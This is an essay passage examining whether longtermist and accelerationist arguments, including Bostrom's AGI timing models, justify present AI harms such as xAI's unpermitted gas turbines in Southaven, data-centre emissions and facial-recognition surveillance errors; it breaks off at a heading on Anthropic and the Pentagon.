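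Delay could be dangerous if something other than AI might destroy civilisation while we wait. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighed that background danger against the danger of launching artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at nearly everything. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent from AI. Suppose that wars and pandemics have a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending civilisation each year, and that a safe AGI would remove this danger. A year's delay would then mean an expected loss of a thousandth of the future, a million times the billionth in Bostrom's calculation.

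This is the best reason for speed that a believer in cosmic value can offer. But it compares one existential risk with another, and the size of the future affects both sides equally. Whether 10¹⁶ or 10³⁸ lives are at stake, we should wait if waiting lowers the overall chance of disaster and hurry if hurrying does. The accelerationist therefore has to show that hurrying lowers that chance.

Some people who share Bostrom's concern for the long term think his conclusion is too narrow. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from Forethought, disputes his principle that existential risk should be the sole priority of people who care equally about all times. It argues that many actions can greatly influence the long-term future in other ways, so following the principle can lead to harmful decisions. For example, the rules governments now set for AI companies may affect how well people live for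 centuries, even if humanity was never going to go extinct.

### Mere ripples

Critics have accused Bostrom of callousness over a passage in an earlier paper, *Existential Risks* (2002). The paper lists disasters that humanity has lived through, including both world wars, the Black Death, AIDS and Bhopal, where gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people living nearby. Bostrom called such events tragic for the people immediately affected, but wrote that for humankind as a whole, even the worst of them are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". He said they had made little difference to how happy or miserable people have been overall, and had not settled what eventually becomes of humanity.

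Bostrom was explaining why our instincts and institutions, which developed by trial and error, may not prepare us for a disaster that allows no second try. He points out in the same paper that calling a disaster endurable does not mean it is acceptable or not very serious. So he is claiming in this passage that something even worse could happen, not that these deaths do not matter.

The ripple metaphor is still bad, because it suggests that nobody needs to do anything about disasters like Bhopal. Someone who lost their family there lost just as much as they would have if the human population had been tiny.

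The historical claim is also doubtful. A few sentences later, Bostrom names the first atomic bomb test as the first existential risk that humans created. That bomb was a product of the Second World War, so at least one of the events he calls ripples seems to have affected humanity's long-term prospects.

His paper does support a distinction between present harms. It leaves the build-up of air pollution off his main list of hazards because pollution is too unlikely to cause a global terminal disaster. The smog in Southaven would therefore count as a ripple in his sense, however bad it is for the people breathing it, but surveillance that led to lock-in would not.

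### Setting the next hundred years aside

The philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, tried to show that the argument does not depend on Bostrom's largest numbers. They started with malaria bed nets, one of the best-supported ways of helping people now, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They then asked how many lives $100 could be expected to add if spent on preventing a catastrophe.

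The arithmetic depends on how many lives the future can be expected to hold. Greaves and MacAskill's scenarios run from 10¹⁴ lives, if humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species, to 10⁴⁵, if digital minds fill the Milky Way. The largest scenario that anyone takes even slightly seriously tends to dominate the average. A 0.01 per cent chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10³² expected lives by itself. Greaves and MacAskill therefore used 10²⁴ as their main estimate, which they thought was too low, and repeated the calculation with two much smaller estimates.

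| Use of $100 | Lives, if the future holds 10²⁴ | Lives, if it holds 10¹⁸ | Lives, if it holds 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed nets (near-term benefit only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Detecting asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

On the smallest estimate, bed nets beat asteroid detection easily and pandemic preparation narrowly, and only AI safety still does better. But the AI safety figures have the weakest evidence. Greaves and MacAskill assumed that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is 0.1 per cent and that a billion dollars of careful spending would prevent one such catastrophe in a hundred. They acknowledge that no hard quantitative evidence exists on this. Their claim therefore depends either on the future being very large or on an informed guess about AI.

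An earlier draft of *The Case for Strong Longtermism* said that when evaluating actions, we can "in the first instance often simply ignore" their effects over the first 100 or even 1,000 years. The 2021 version says something similar in less provocative words. The reasoning is that if the far-future benefits of our options range from zero to a million lives, and their near-term benefits from zero to one, we can find the best options by looking at the far future alone.

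Far-future effects narrow the choice only "in the first instance". They produce a shortlist of options that are nearly the best, and near-term effects can then decide among those. Greaves and MacAskill measure "near-best" as a proportion of the greatest benefit available, so an option that falls short by a quarter of a billionth clearly qualifies. If turbines with and without pollution controls are about equally good for the far future, then under this method the turbines with controls are the better choice because of their near-term effects.

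The claim also covers only a limited set of decisions. Greaves and MacAskill defend it for a society or person deciding how to spend money that could go to any cause, and for someone choosing a career. They say it is "possible, but far from obvious" that far-future effects also matter most in a much wider class of decisions. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, likewise see a gap between the minimal longtermism that the standard arguments establish and a more expansive kind. The standard arguments therefore do not cover a company's decision to run turbines without a permit.

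### From a large number to an excuse

Someone who wants to excuse a present harm by appealing to a vast future needs all of the following premises:

1. The future could contain an enormous number of lives.
2. Those lives would mostly be worth living.
3. Creating a worthwhile life counts for as much as saving one, however far in the future it is.
4. We should judge actions by their expected value, even when the probabilities are minute.
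5. Something we can do now would, on balance, improve the odds of that future.
6. We could not improve the odds as much without causing the harm.
7. No side constraint forbids us to cause it.

Bostrom's 2003 paper and Greaves and MacAskill's starting case use only the first five. Those are enough to recommend spending on safety, though people worried about fanaticism reject the fourth. Arguing that we may also do harm for the sake of the future requires the last two as well.

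A worked example shows how little the harm itself affects the answer. Suppose that a project will kill 10⁴ people, or ten thousand, and will raise the chance of a future with 10³⁵ lives by 10⁻²⁰. The expected gain is

10³⁵ × 10⁻²⁰ = 10¹⁵ lives.

Subtracting the ten thousand deaths makes almost no difference, because the project gains a hundred billion expected lives for each person it kills. It would still look well worth doing if it killed a hundred million people.

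Now suppose that the project also raises the risk of extinction by 10⁻¹⁹. The expected loss is 10³⁵ × 10⁻¹⁹ = 10¹⁶ lives, ten times the gain, so the project now has a net expected loss of 9 × 10¹⁵ lives. The ten thousand deaths are again too few to change the result, which depends on which of the two probabilities is larger.

Timing matters just as much. On Bostrom's assumptions, an improvement of 10⁻²⁰ in the odds of a billion-year future is worth about a third of a millisecond of delay. If a data centre improved the odds by that much but delayed the settlement of the stars by one second, the loss would be about three thousand times the gain. Nobody can predict a data centre's effect on the distant future to within a second.

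Even if we know all the probabilities, a vast future gives us no reason to choose a harmful version of the project over a harmless one unless causing the harm improves the odds further. Suppose two versions improve the odds equally, but one kills ten thousand people and the other kills nobody. The 10³⁵ future lives count equally for both, so the harmless version is better by ten thousand lives.

A defender could correctly reply that the further improvement need only be tiny, since 10⁻³¹ of a future with 10³⁵ lives is worth ten thousand lives. But if the harm made the future worse by the same fraction, it would be disastrous, so the defender needs evidence about whether it makes the future better or worse. In Southaven, for instance, running turbines without a permit might turn the public against AI projects that would have helped.

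In a footnote, Greaves and MacAskill ask whether strong longtermism would justify the guillotine if the French Revolution led to more liberal and democratic societies. They answer no, partly because there is nearly always another way to achieve a similar amount of long-term good, and France could have become a liberal democracy without the Reign of Terror. Their central argument has a similar restriction, because it compares the best near-term benefits with the far-future benefits that we can get "without net near-future harm". This restriction would permit a project that hurt some people and helped others more, but it rules out sacrificing the present as a whole.

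### Does a life that never begins count as a loss?

The moral conclusion depends mostly on the third premise, that creating a life counts for as much as saving one. When Bostrom writes that we lose 10²⁹ lives a second, he means that people who could have lived never will, not that anybody dies.

On the total view, this is a real loss, in principle as bad as existing people losing the same amount of well-being. The view has some appeal because it explains why most of us would be sorry if humanity ended with the present generation, even if everyone alive died peacefully in old age. It also treats people equally regardless of when they live, which seems right when we think about burying nuclear waste that could poison somebody in a thousand years.

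The main problem with the total view is what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. Suppose one world has ten billion people with wonderful lives, each containing 100 units of well-being, for a total of a trillion. Another has 20 trillion people with lives barely worth living, each containing a tenth of a unit, for a total of two trillion. The total view implies that the second world is better. If machine minds take few resources to run, this may become a practical problem, because the best use of a galaxy might be to fill it with as many barely contented minds as possible, which few successionists seem to have in mind when they talk about superior beings.

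Giving new lives less weight than existing ones does little to avoid the conclusion when the numbers are this large. If creating a life counts for only a millionth as much as saving one, the project in the worked example still gains the equivalent of a billion lives. To keep huge numbers of possible people from dominating the calculation, we would have to give them no weight or limit the total value their lives can add.

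On a person-affecting view that counts only the eight billion people alive today, the example's 10⁻²⁰ reduction in extinction risk saves less than one ten-billionth of a life in expectation, which could not justify killing one person. Considering a view of this kind in 2003, Bostrom reasoned that if nobody now alive will live long enough to benefit from the settlement of space, each existing person would lose about 40 years of life to extinction. That harm is in roughly the same range as the harm from poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing extinction would be very important but "not completely dominating".

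The main problem with the person-affecting view is that it makes it hard to explain why we should not harm future generations. Almost any large policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so it changes which people are born. Suppose we burn coal for another 50 years, and people in 2200 suffer from the heat. If we had stopped, those people would never have existed, and others would have lived in their place. If their lives are still worth living, our policy has not made any of them worse off, so on a strict person-affecting view its effects on them do not count against it. Greaves and MacAskill point out that almost all the expected damage from climate change comes from its effects on people not yet born, so the view may remove most of the case for preventing that damage.

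A person-affecting view that removes the 10³⁵ possible lives from the calculation also removes most of the people whom today's emissions will eventually harm, which is a problem for critics who hope to use it to defend present people against cosmic speculation. Some versions avoid this problem by matching the people in one possible future with the people in another and comparing how well off they are. But these versions also tend to agree with the total view about an AI takeover that leaves a large population living badly, as Greaves and MacAskill note. So a person-affecting view can reject the claim that extinction deprives trillions of people of life, but a plausible version still leaves us responsible for how well future people live.

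### Counting only the people alive now

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) shows that an argument which ignores future people may still favour speed over caution and over protecting the neighbours of data centres. About 170,000 people die every day, and he argues that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, might cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them. He compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

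The simplest model in the paper offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, everyone's risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which works out at about 1,400 more years of life. If it fails, everyone dies immediately. With a probability x of failure, launching increases life expectancy if

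(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

This is true whenever x is below about 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If success raised the remaining years from 40 to 60, the same formula would allow a risk of only one in three.

Bostrom's next model lets us wait while researchers make AI safer. Waiting reduces the chance of disaster, but about one person in 40 dies each year before the launch. He calls the initial risk p₀, the annual death rates before and after a successful launch m₀ and m₁, and the rate at which safety improves r. The best time to wait is

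t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)],

or no time at all if this comes out negative. Suppose that the risk starts at 50 per cent and that each year of safety work removes a tenth of what remains. The formula then recommends waiting about nine years and launching with a 19 per cent chance of killing everyone. If the risk starts at 10 per cent, it recommends launching at once.

The launch comes when the risk is 19 per cent because cutting it by another tenth would then take a year and save about as many people as would die during the wait. The model counts only the lives of existing people, so it gives no extra weight to human extinction.

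More complicated versions of the model change the length of the delay but not the general result. If people value later years of life less than earlier ones, they should be more cautious. Giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch, because people who are old or ill have less time to wait. Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers have a real AGI to study. He therefore suggests moving quickly until AGI exists and then perhaps pausing for months or a few years before deploying it fully, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But he warns that a badly designed pause could backfire, for instance by moving the work to less scrupulous developers, and says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

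In his 2003 paper, he argued that a utilitarian should accept more than 10 million years of delay to reduce existential risk by one percentage point. With the life expectancies in the 2026 paper, that reduction adds about 14 years of life per person, while a year's delay takes away about 34 when the risk is low, so it justifies a delay of only five months. Nearly all of this difference comes from whether we count people who do not exist yet.

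In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. On LessWrong, one critic complained that the paper's choice of moral view settles the answer in advance. If we assume that humanity should gamble almost anything on immortality for people now alive, and that only AI can provide it, the critic argued, then of course we should gamble on AI. Bostrom replied that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct or endorse it all things considered. He thought it worth studying because it might form part of a more plausible view.

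The critic has a point, but Bostrom's defence is reasonable too, since philosophers often work out what a theory implies before deciding whether to believe it. The bigger problem is that even people who care only about those now alive should doubt how the model counts their interests. A pill with a 97 per cent chance of killing you and everyone you know, and a 3 per cent chance of giving all of you 1,400 years, would offer 42 expected years instead of 40, but hardly anyone would take it. People want their children to grow up, and many want humanity to continue after them. Other commenters pointed out that a failed launch could leave people in permanent servitude, which might be worse than death, and that better medicine might extend lives without a superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that progress in longevity medicine would be a reason to wait longer.

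Unlike the cosmic argument, however, the 2026 argument lets someone defend the Southaven turbines by counting only people who already exist. If 170,000 people die every day, about two die every second. Suppose again that the pollution will kill ten people. If running the turbines brings forward a cure for ageing by more than five seconds, it saves more people than the pollution kills. Bostrom's advice to hurry towards AGI also seems to favour the turbines.

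But hurrying by a day would save at most 170,000 of the world's eight billion people, so it does more harm than good if it raises the chance of everyone dying by more than about one in 50,000. Saving those lives also depends on the turbines bringing the cure forward. Bostrom writes that it is unclear which developer is ahead and that any lead is only a few months, so the cure might have come just as soon if xAI had waited for its permits.

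## Does a vast future excuse AI's environmental costs?

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, estimates that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17 per cent more than the year before. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose 50 per cent, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) gives world consumption as 28,600 TWh, so data centres used about 1.7 per cent of the total.

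In its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026, the agency expects data centres to use about 1,000 TWh a year by 2030. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) attributes this figure to the scenario that follows governments' stated policies. Kitson's *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (2026) reports that data centres' carbon dioxide emissions would rise by 70 per cent by the same year. Emissions grow more slowly than electricity use because the average unit of power gets a little cleaner, but the power mix varies widely by region. By 2030, natural gas is expected to supply about 60 per cent of the electricity for large data centres in the United States, coal nearly half of it for AI data centres in China, and renewables about 70 per cent in the European Union.

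Data centres also do much work unrelated to AI. In a peer-reviewed paper published in the journal *Patterns* in December 2025, the researcher Alex de Vries-Gao tried to isolate AI's share. He estimated that AI systems emitted 33 to 80 million tonnes of carbon dioxide that year and used 313 to 765 billion litres of water. The ranges are wide because companies rarely publish separate figures for AI.

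Companies have been more willing to publish how much energy and water a single query uses. Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity, enough to run a 10-watt bulb for about a minute and a half, and 0.26 millilitres of water, or about five drops. Sam Altman had given similar figures for ChatGPT two months earlier.

| | One median text prompt (Google) | World total, 2025 |
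|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.24 watt-hours | 485 TWh (all data centres) |
| Carbon dioxide | 0.03 grams | 33–80 million tonnes (AI only) |
| Water | 0.26 millilitres | 313–765 billion litres (AI only) |

### From one prompt to the world total

The two columns hardly seem to describe the same technology. If each prompt uses 0.26 millilitres of water, every person on Earth would have to send about 400 prompts a day to reach even the lower estimate for water use.

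Most of the gap comes from what each figure includes. Google counted the water that cools its data centres but not the water that power stations use, whereas de Vries-Gao counted both. Google also lowered its carbon figure to account for the clean electricity it buys. And because its figures are for a median text prompt, they exclude model training and uses of AI that need more computation.

Heavier uses of AI can greatly increase its total energy use. The IEA calculates that if simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1 per cent of what data centres use today. But generating a video, or having an AI agent work through a long task, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple query. If one query in a hundred became a task that used a thousand times the energy, the total energy used by those queries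 would rise elevenfold. So data centres can use more electricity every year even though the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen by at least 90 per cent a year.

AI's environmental impact seems trivial to people who look at single queries and urgent to those who look at totals, but each number suits a different decision. Someone wondering whether to ask a chatbot for a recipe can ignore the climate. A state deciding whether to allow a gas plant can't, because its decision covers billions of queries and a good deal of training. A company that defends the plant by citing the impact of one query is using the wrong number, as is a critic who shames individual users by citing the impact of the plant.

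Data centres' total emissions are still modest compared with those of the rest of the economy. The IEA's April report projected that they would emit around 350 million tonnes in 2035, about 2 per cent of the electricity sector's emissions. But smog and soot mostly harm people who live near the source, so a global percentage doesn't measure how polluted the air is in Southaven.

### Southaven in late 2026

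The 27 turbines in the NAACP's original complaint could alone make xAI's site the largest industrial source of nitrogen oxides in the Memphis area, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing*. Residents of Boxtown, a historically Black community in south Memphis less than ten miles from the site, had already fought similar turbines at Colossus 1.

The number of unpermitted turbines in Southaven later peaked at 69, according to The Daily Memphian's *SpaceXAI removes 11 controversial turbines from Southaven*, and the alleged emissions grew roughly in proportion. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* puts them at over 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde a year. These figures are still allegations, but a study in November provided better evidence. It found that the plant had sharply increased local emissions,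 as The Daily Memphian's *SpaceX power plant caused local emissions to jump, study finds* reported. This doesn't show how many people became ill, but it makes the residents' complaint harder to dismiss as a worry about what might happen.

xAI has one good point in its favour. In July 2025, before the first of these turbines arrived, Mississippi's environmental regulator told the company that they would not need permits. Each turbine sat on a trailer, which made it "mobile" in the regulator's view, and each would stay for less than 12 months, which made it temporary. Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, reports that the company said it had relied on this advice. The NAACP replied that each machine weighs 200,000 pounds and is over 100 feet long, and that there is nothing mobile about the plant (Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order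 Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down* (2026) quotes the filing).

Judge Debra M. Brown let the case go ahead in October, agreeing with the NAACP that the turbines are not mobile sources. She found that the regulator had "fairly notified" xAI of its position, but that this position did not bind the court. The company may therefore have believed that it was acting lawfully. That belief would affect how much blame it deserves, but not whether exposing people to the smog was necessary.

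The federal government also tried to end the case, but the court refused on 19 October. The Justice Department had claimed an unlimited veto over lawsuits of this kind, according to Earthjustice's *The Battle to Stop the AI Industry’s Illegal Pollution*. It had also argued that shutting down the turbines would threaten national security, according to MLex's *US DOJ says shutting down xAI's gas turbines in Mississippi*. Unlike a future civilisation in another galaxy, national security is a benefit to people who exist now, and officials can be asked for evidence of it.

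The company, now called SpaceXAI, agreed with the state regulator in July to remove all the temporary turbines by 2027 (Nguyen, 2026, *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*). By August it had removed 11 of them.

Mississippi's permit board upheld its permission for 41 permanent turbines after a hearing on 9 and 10 November, according to Ireland (2026), in *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*. Residents will therefore still live near a gas plant even if the NAACP wins its case over the temporary turbines.

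### Will AI repay the carbon?

The most popular defence of AI's emissions is that AI will help solve climate change. Altman wrote in 2024 that "fixing the climate" would be one of AI's triumphs, along with a space colony and the discovery of all of physics. That October, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, told an energy conference in Washington that the world would miss its climate goals anyway. He said he would rather bet on AI solving the problem than constrain AI and still have the problem.

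Some published estimates suggest that AI could prevent far more emissions than data centres produce. In its 2025 report *Energy and AI*, the IEA estimated that wide adoption of existing AI applications could avoid about 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035, four times the 350 million tonnes it now expects from data centres that year. *Green and intelligent* (2025), by the economist Nicholas Stern and colleagues, estimated that AI could cut emissions from electricity, meat and dairy, and cars by between 3.2 and 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035, mainly by helping cleaner products to improve and spread faster. Its highest estimate for data centre emissions was 1.6 billion tonnes.

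If these numbers are right, AI could prevent more emissions than it causes. But the data centres' emissions are almost certain, while somebody still has to make the savings. A power company has to buy the software, train its staff and share its data. The IEA found in a survey that a lack of digital skills was the largest single barrier for energy companies, and only 10 per cent of the world's electricity consumption falls under open-data policies. Building a bigger data centre in Memphis doesn't remove these barriers. AI's energy use is growing faster than the energy industry is adopting the tools, as Eco-Business reports in *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*.

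Economic growth from AI could also offset the energy it saves. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save over 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, or 3 per cent of the world's final energy consumption. It also estimates that if AI boosts economic growth, global energy demand could rise by between 1 and 4 per cent in the same year. The two percentages have slightly different bases, but they are close enough that growth could cancel the whole saving. Whether that is bad for the climate depends on how clean the extra energy is. It would be odd to object to the growth itself, which might make many people better off, but someone defending AI can't count the savings and leave out the extra demand.

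The savings also come mostly from software that does things like predict faults in electrical transformers or reduce the fuel a cement works burns. Anyone who counts them in favour of a particular AI system, such as a chatbot, has to show that it does this kind of work, not just that it runs on similar chips.

Altman and Schmidt might answer that they had something far more capable in mind. A draft philosophy chapter, *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, argues against making climate change worse now in the hope that superintelligence will fix it later. Part of its case has dated quickly because it relies on the weaknesses of older language models. Its better argument is that even a machine that could solve any soluble problem might need so much computing and time that its answer to climate change came too late. One could add that we already know many of the answers, such as building wind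 farms and insulating houses, and that the usual obstacles are money, planning permission and people who would lose out. A superintelligence might make the technologies so cheap that these obstacles hardly mattered, but that hope depends on prices and politics as well as intelligence.

Schmidt's bet also offers only two options, constraining AI or letting companies burn whatever fuel they like to power it. A company can instead run the same computers on cleaner power. The forecasts for Europe and the United States differ in how clean the power is. There is no obvious reason why training an AI on wind power would make it worse at climate science. Clean power may take longer to connect, so Schmidt needs to show that a few months' delay would harm the climate more than burning the extra gas.

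### Energy use as a measure of progress

Guillaume Verdon, who founded effective accelerationism under the name Beff Jezos, takes the more radical view that if progress consists of using more energy, a data centre's high consumption is an achievement and needs no future benefit to justify it. He and a pseudonymous co-author set out the idea in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), drawing on work by the physicist Jeremy England.

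England started from a result about very small systems. Suppose a change releases an amount of heat *Q* into surroundings at temperature *T*. The chance of the change happening, compared with the chance of exactly the reverse happening, is

P(forward) ÷ P(reverse) = e^(Q/kT),

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. If *Q* is seven times *kT*, the change is about 1,100 times as likely as its reverse. Changes that release a lot of heat are therefore very hard to undo. England suggested that matter with a steady outside source of energy, such as sunlight, might for this reason drift towards arrangements that are good at absorbing energy and shedding it as heat, and that this might help to explain the origin of life.

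Verdon's argument builds on this in roughly four steps:

1. Matter with an outside source of energy tends towards arrangements that capture and shed more of it.
2. Life is such an arrangement, and intelligence helps life to find new sources of energy.
3. The universe therefore favours civilisations that grow more intelligent and use more energy.
4. We should go along with this, and build more intelligence and use more energy as fast as we can.

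The first step is an interesting hypothesis, but the equation compares a change with its own reverse and does not imply that everything ends up using as much energy as possible. The third step introduces the word "favours", which in physics can only mean "makes more likely". The fourth step uses it to mean something like "wants", and the manifesto talks of following the "will of the universe". But a forest fire releases in an afternoon the energy that trees took decades to store, and nobody thinks physics gives us a reason to start one.

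Energy use also fails as a measure of progress in cases that accelerationists care about. If progress were energy use, a chip that did the same work with a tenth of the electricity would be a step backwards. Verdon plainly doesn't believe that, since his company, Extropic, is trying to build far more efficient chips. His manifesto avoids the problem by praising civilisations that convert energy into "utility". That is much more sensible, but it makes utility what counts, and a child's asthma attack is a loss of utility. Verdon therefore has to weigh that harm like everybody else, which he can't do using thermodynamics.

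People with plenty of energy can heat their homes, refrigerate vaccines and travel to see their families, and billions of people still have too little. That is a good reason to want much more energy in the world. But because this reason rests on what energy does for people, it favours clean power over dirty power and gives no special priority to data centres.

### The energy it takes to raise a person

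In February 2026, at an AI summit in India, Altman complained that people compare the energy needed to train an AI with the energy a person needs to answer one question. He said that training a human also takes a lot of energy, including about 20 years of life and all the food eaten in that time. He thought it would be fairer to compare a trained model with a trained person, and that by this measure AI had probably already caught up in energy efficiency.

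His arithmetic is plausible. Someone who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day takes in about 17,000 kilowatt-hours over 20 years. David Patterson and colleagues estimated in 2021 that training GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, took 1.287 million kilowatt-hours, as much energy as about 76 people get from food in 20 years. Newer models take far more energy to train, but each answers questions for millions of users.

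Bill Tomlinson and colleagues had already made a similar comparison in a peer-reviewed paper, *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI than for humans* (2024). They estimated that an AI emits between 130 and 1,500 times less carbon per page of text than a human writer. They calculated the writer's emissions by multiplying a person's entire annual carbon footprint by the fraction of the year spent writing the page.

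The writer still eats lunch and heats her flat when an AI writes the page, so the AI's emissions come on top of hers. The comparison would show a real saving only if the AI's existence meant that she did not exist, which Altman was surely not proposing, or if she spent the free hour on something less polluting than writing. She might do that, or she might do something more polluting, such as going for a drive.

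Sridhar Vembu, the founder of the software company Zoho, objected that he did not want a world in which we equate a piece of technology with a human being. One argument for his objection is that we don't feed children for 20 years to get answers out of them. Their lives are a large part of what the energy is for, whereas we run a data centre for some other purpose. A successionist might say the same of a conscious AI's life as of a child's, but Altman's comparison was about the energy needed to produce answers.

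Altman conceded in the same conversation that worrying about AI's total energy use is fair, and said the world needs to move quickly to nuclear, wind and solar power. Given that concession, his remark about raising humans corrects a misleading comparison but does not weaken the case against the Southaven turbines.

### Who benefits and who pays

All three defences compare one total with another. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues (2021) objected that language models benefit some people and harm others. They asked whether it was fair for residents of the Maldives, which the rising sea may cover by 2100, to bear the environmental harm from ever larger English-language models when nobody was building similar models for Dhivehi, their language.

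Some of the paper's evidence no longer holds. It cited an estimate that one method of designing and training a model emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Patterson and colleagues, who had access to Google's own data, later put the figure at 3.2 tonnes. The language gap has also narrowed. Today's models work in many languages, though usually less well in those with little text online, and a student in the Maldives may benefit a lot from a free chatbot.

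On the other hand, a single training run now matters much less than the number of people using the resulting model. According to the IEA, the largest model providers reported that their active users tripled in the past year. Much of the damage is also closer to home than in 2021, when the obvious victims were far away and were harmed through the climate. The residents of Southaven live in one of the world's richest countries, but they live near the turbines and benefit from the AI no more than a Grok user in London does.

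The objection is therefore still a good one, even with better numbers. It doesn't imply that nobody may ever bear a cost for someone else's benefit, since every road and power station would then be wrong. The usual remedies are to reduce the harm, compensate the people who suffer it and give them a real say in the decision. Southaven's residents did get a hearing, but the state overrode their unanimous objections. (Whether a large enough benefit could override the residents' right not to be harmed is a further question.)

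### Carbon and future people

Carbon emissions harm both people alive now and people yet to come, so the debate over AI's environmental costs is not a contest between the two. Around a fifth of the carbon dioxide we emit today will still be in the atmosphere in a thousand years.

R. Daniel Bressler's *The mortality cost of carbon* (2021) estimates that every 4,400 tonnes or so of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 would cause one extra death by 2100. At that rate, the 350 million tonnes that the IEA expects from data centres in 2035 would kill about 80,000 people. The estimate is very uncertain, and its range includes no extra deaths at all. Its central figure assumes severe warming; with strong climate policy, the toll would fall by about half, to some 40,000 deaths from one year's emissions. Some of the harm is already happening. 金融界's *IEA拉响能源“需求警报* (2026), a Chinese report on the *World Energy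 Outlook*, says that extreme heat killed an estimated 50,000 people in Europe in the summer of 2026 and that warming passes 1.5°C in every IEA scenario.

Someone who says that a life counts equally whenever it is lived has to count these deaths in full. Even if 80,000 deaths are few beside the number of people who might one day live among the stars, they still need a reason to think that burning the gas makes that future more likely. They might also hope that a later AI will remove the carbon from the air before it does most of its damage. That depends on the AI arriving in time, on its being safe and on somebody paying for the work, and the people who will suffer if any of that goes wrong can't be asked whether they accept the risk.

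## Can long-run aims justify AI surveillance?

Surveillance, unlike pollution, might protect the distant future directly, by stopping someone from destroying civilisation. Burning gas in Southaven helps a future civilisation only if it brings about the right kind of AI. But critics of surveillance can also appeal to the far future, because surveillance might help a government stay in power for ever.

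Until recently, the cost of labour limited how many people a government could watch. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 90,000 full-time staff and even more informants in a country of 16 million, and still could not follow everybody. Watching one person for 16 waking hours takes two eight-hour shifts, so a government would need more watchers than citizens to watch everyone this way.

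AI can do most of this work. Face-matching software turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers and searches a database for the most similar lists, so one officer can compare a stranger with millions of photographs in seconds. Other software transcribes phone calls, and a language model can search the transcripts, or a whole population's messages, for any that mention a protest. Officers then need to check only what the software flags.

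*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) cites research that found AI surveillance in every major region, under governments ranging from closed autocracies to advanced democracies. Private companies supply much of it. Amazon's Ring, which makes doorbell cameras, had partnerships with more than 2,000 American police departments by 2021, and its employees had advised officers on how to persuade hesitant residents to share footage.

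### Wrong matches

In February 2025, a woman in Manhattan told police that a delivery man had exposed himself to her. Detectives ran a grainy security-camera image through facial recognition software. It listed Trevis Williams as a possible match, and the woman then picked him out of a photo lineup. Police arrested him in April and held him for more than two days. He was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described, and his phone's location data put him about 12 miles away at the time. The case against him was dismissed in July, The New York Times reported.

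Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, lost much more. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, used face matching to identify her as a suspect in a bank fraud, and US marshals arrested her in July 2025. She stayed in jail until 24 December, when prosecutors dropped the charges because her bank records showed she had been in Tennessee, more than 1,000 miles away. She lost her home while in jail, according to WDAY, a Fargo television station.

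In both cases, the software produced a lead and people treated it as a confirmed match. A larger database increases the risk of this mistake because it is more likely to contain a stranger who closely resembles the suspect. That resemblance can also mislead a witness or detective who looks at the same picture, so their agreement with the software is weaker evidence than it seems.

Since 2025, American immigration officers have had an app called Mobile Fortify, which they use in the street to photograph people's faces and search government databases for their names and immigration status. In January 2026, the news site 404 Media reported that the app had given two different wrong names for a woman agents had detained in Oregon.

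Police could have avoided these two wrongful arrests, just as xAI could have avoided running turbines without a permit. A detective could have spared Lipps five months in jail by asking for her bank records in the summer instead of leaving them until December. No plausible account of the distant future depends on that delay.

Greater accuracy would prevent some mistakes of this kind, but it would not make surveillance harmless. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) gives China's use of face recognition on Uyghurs and other minorities as an example of an extremely harmful use of AI. Greater accuracy would make that system more harmful.

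### Anthropic and the Pentagon

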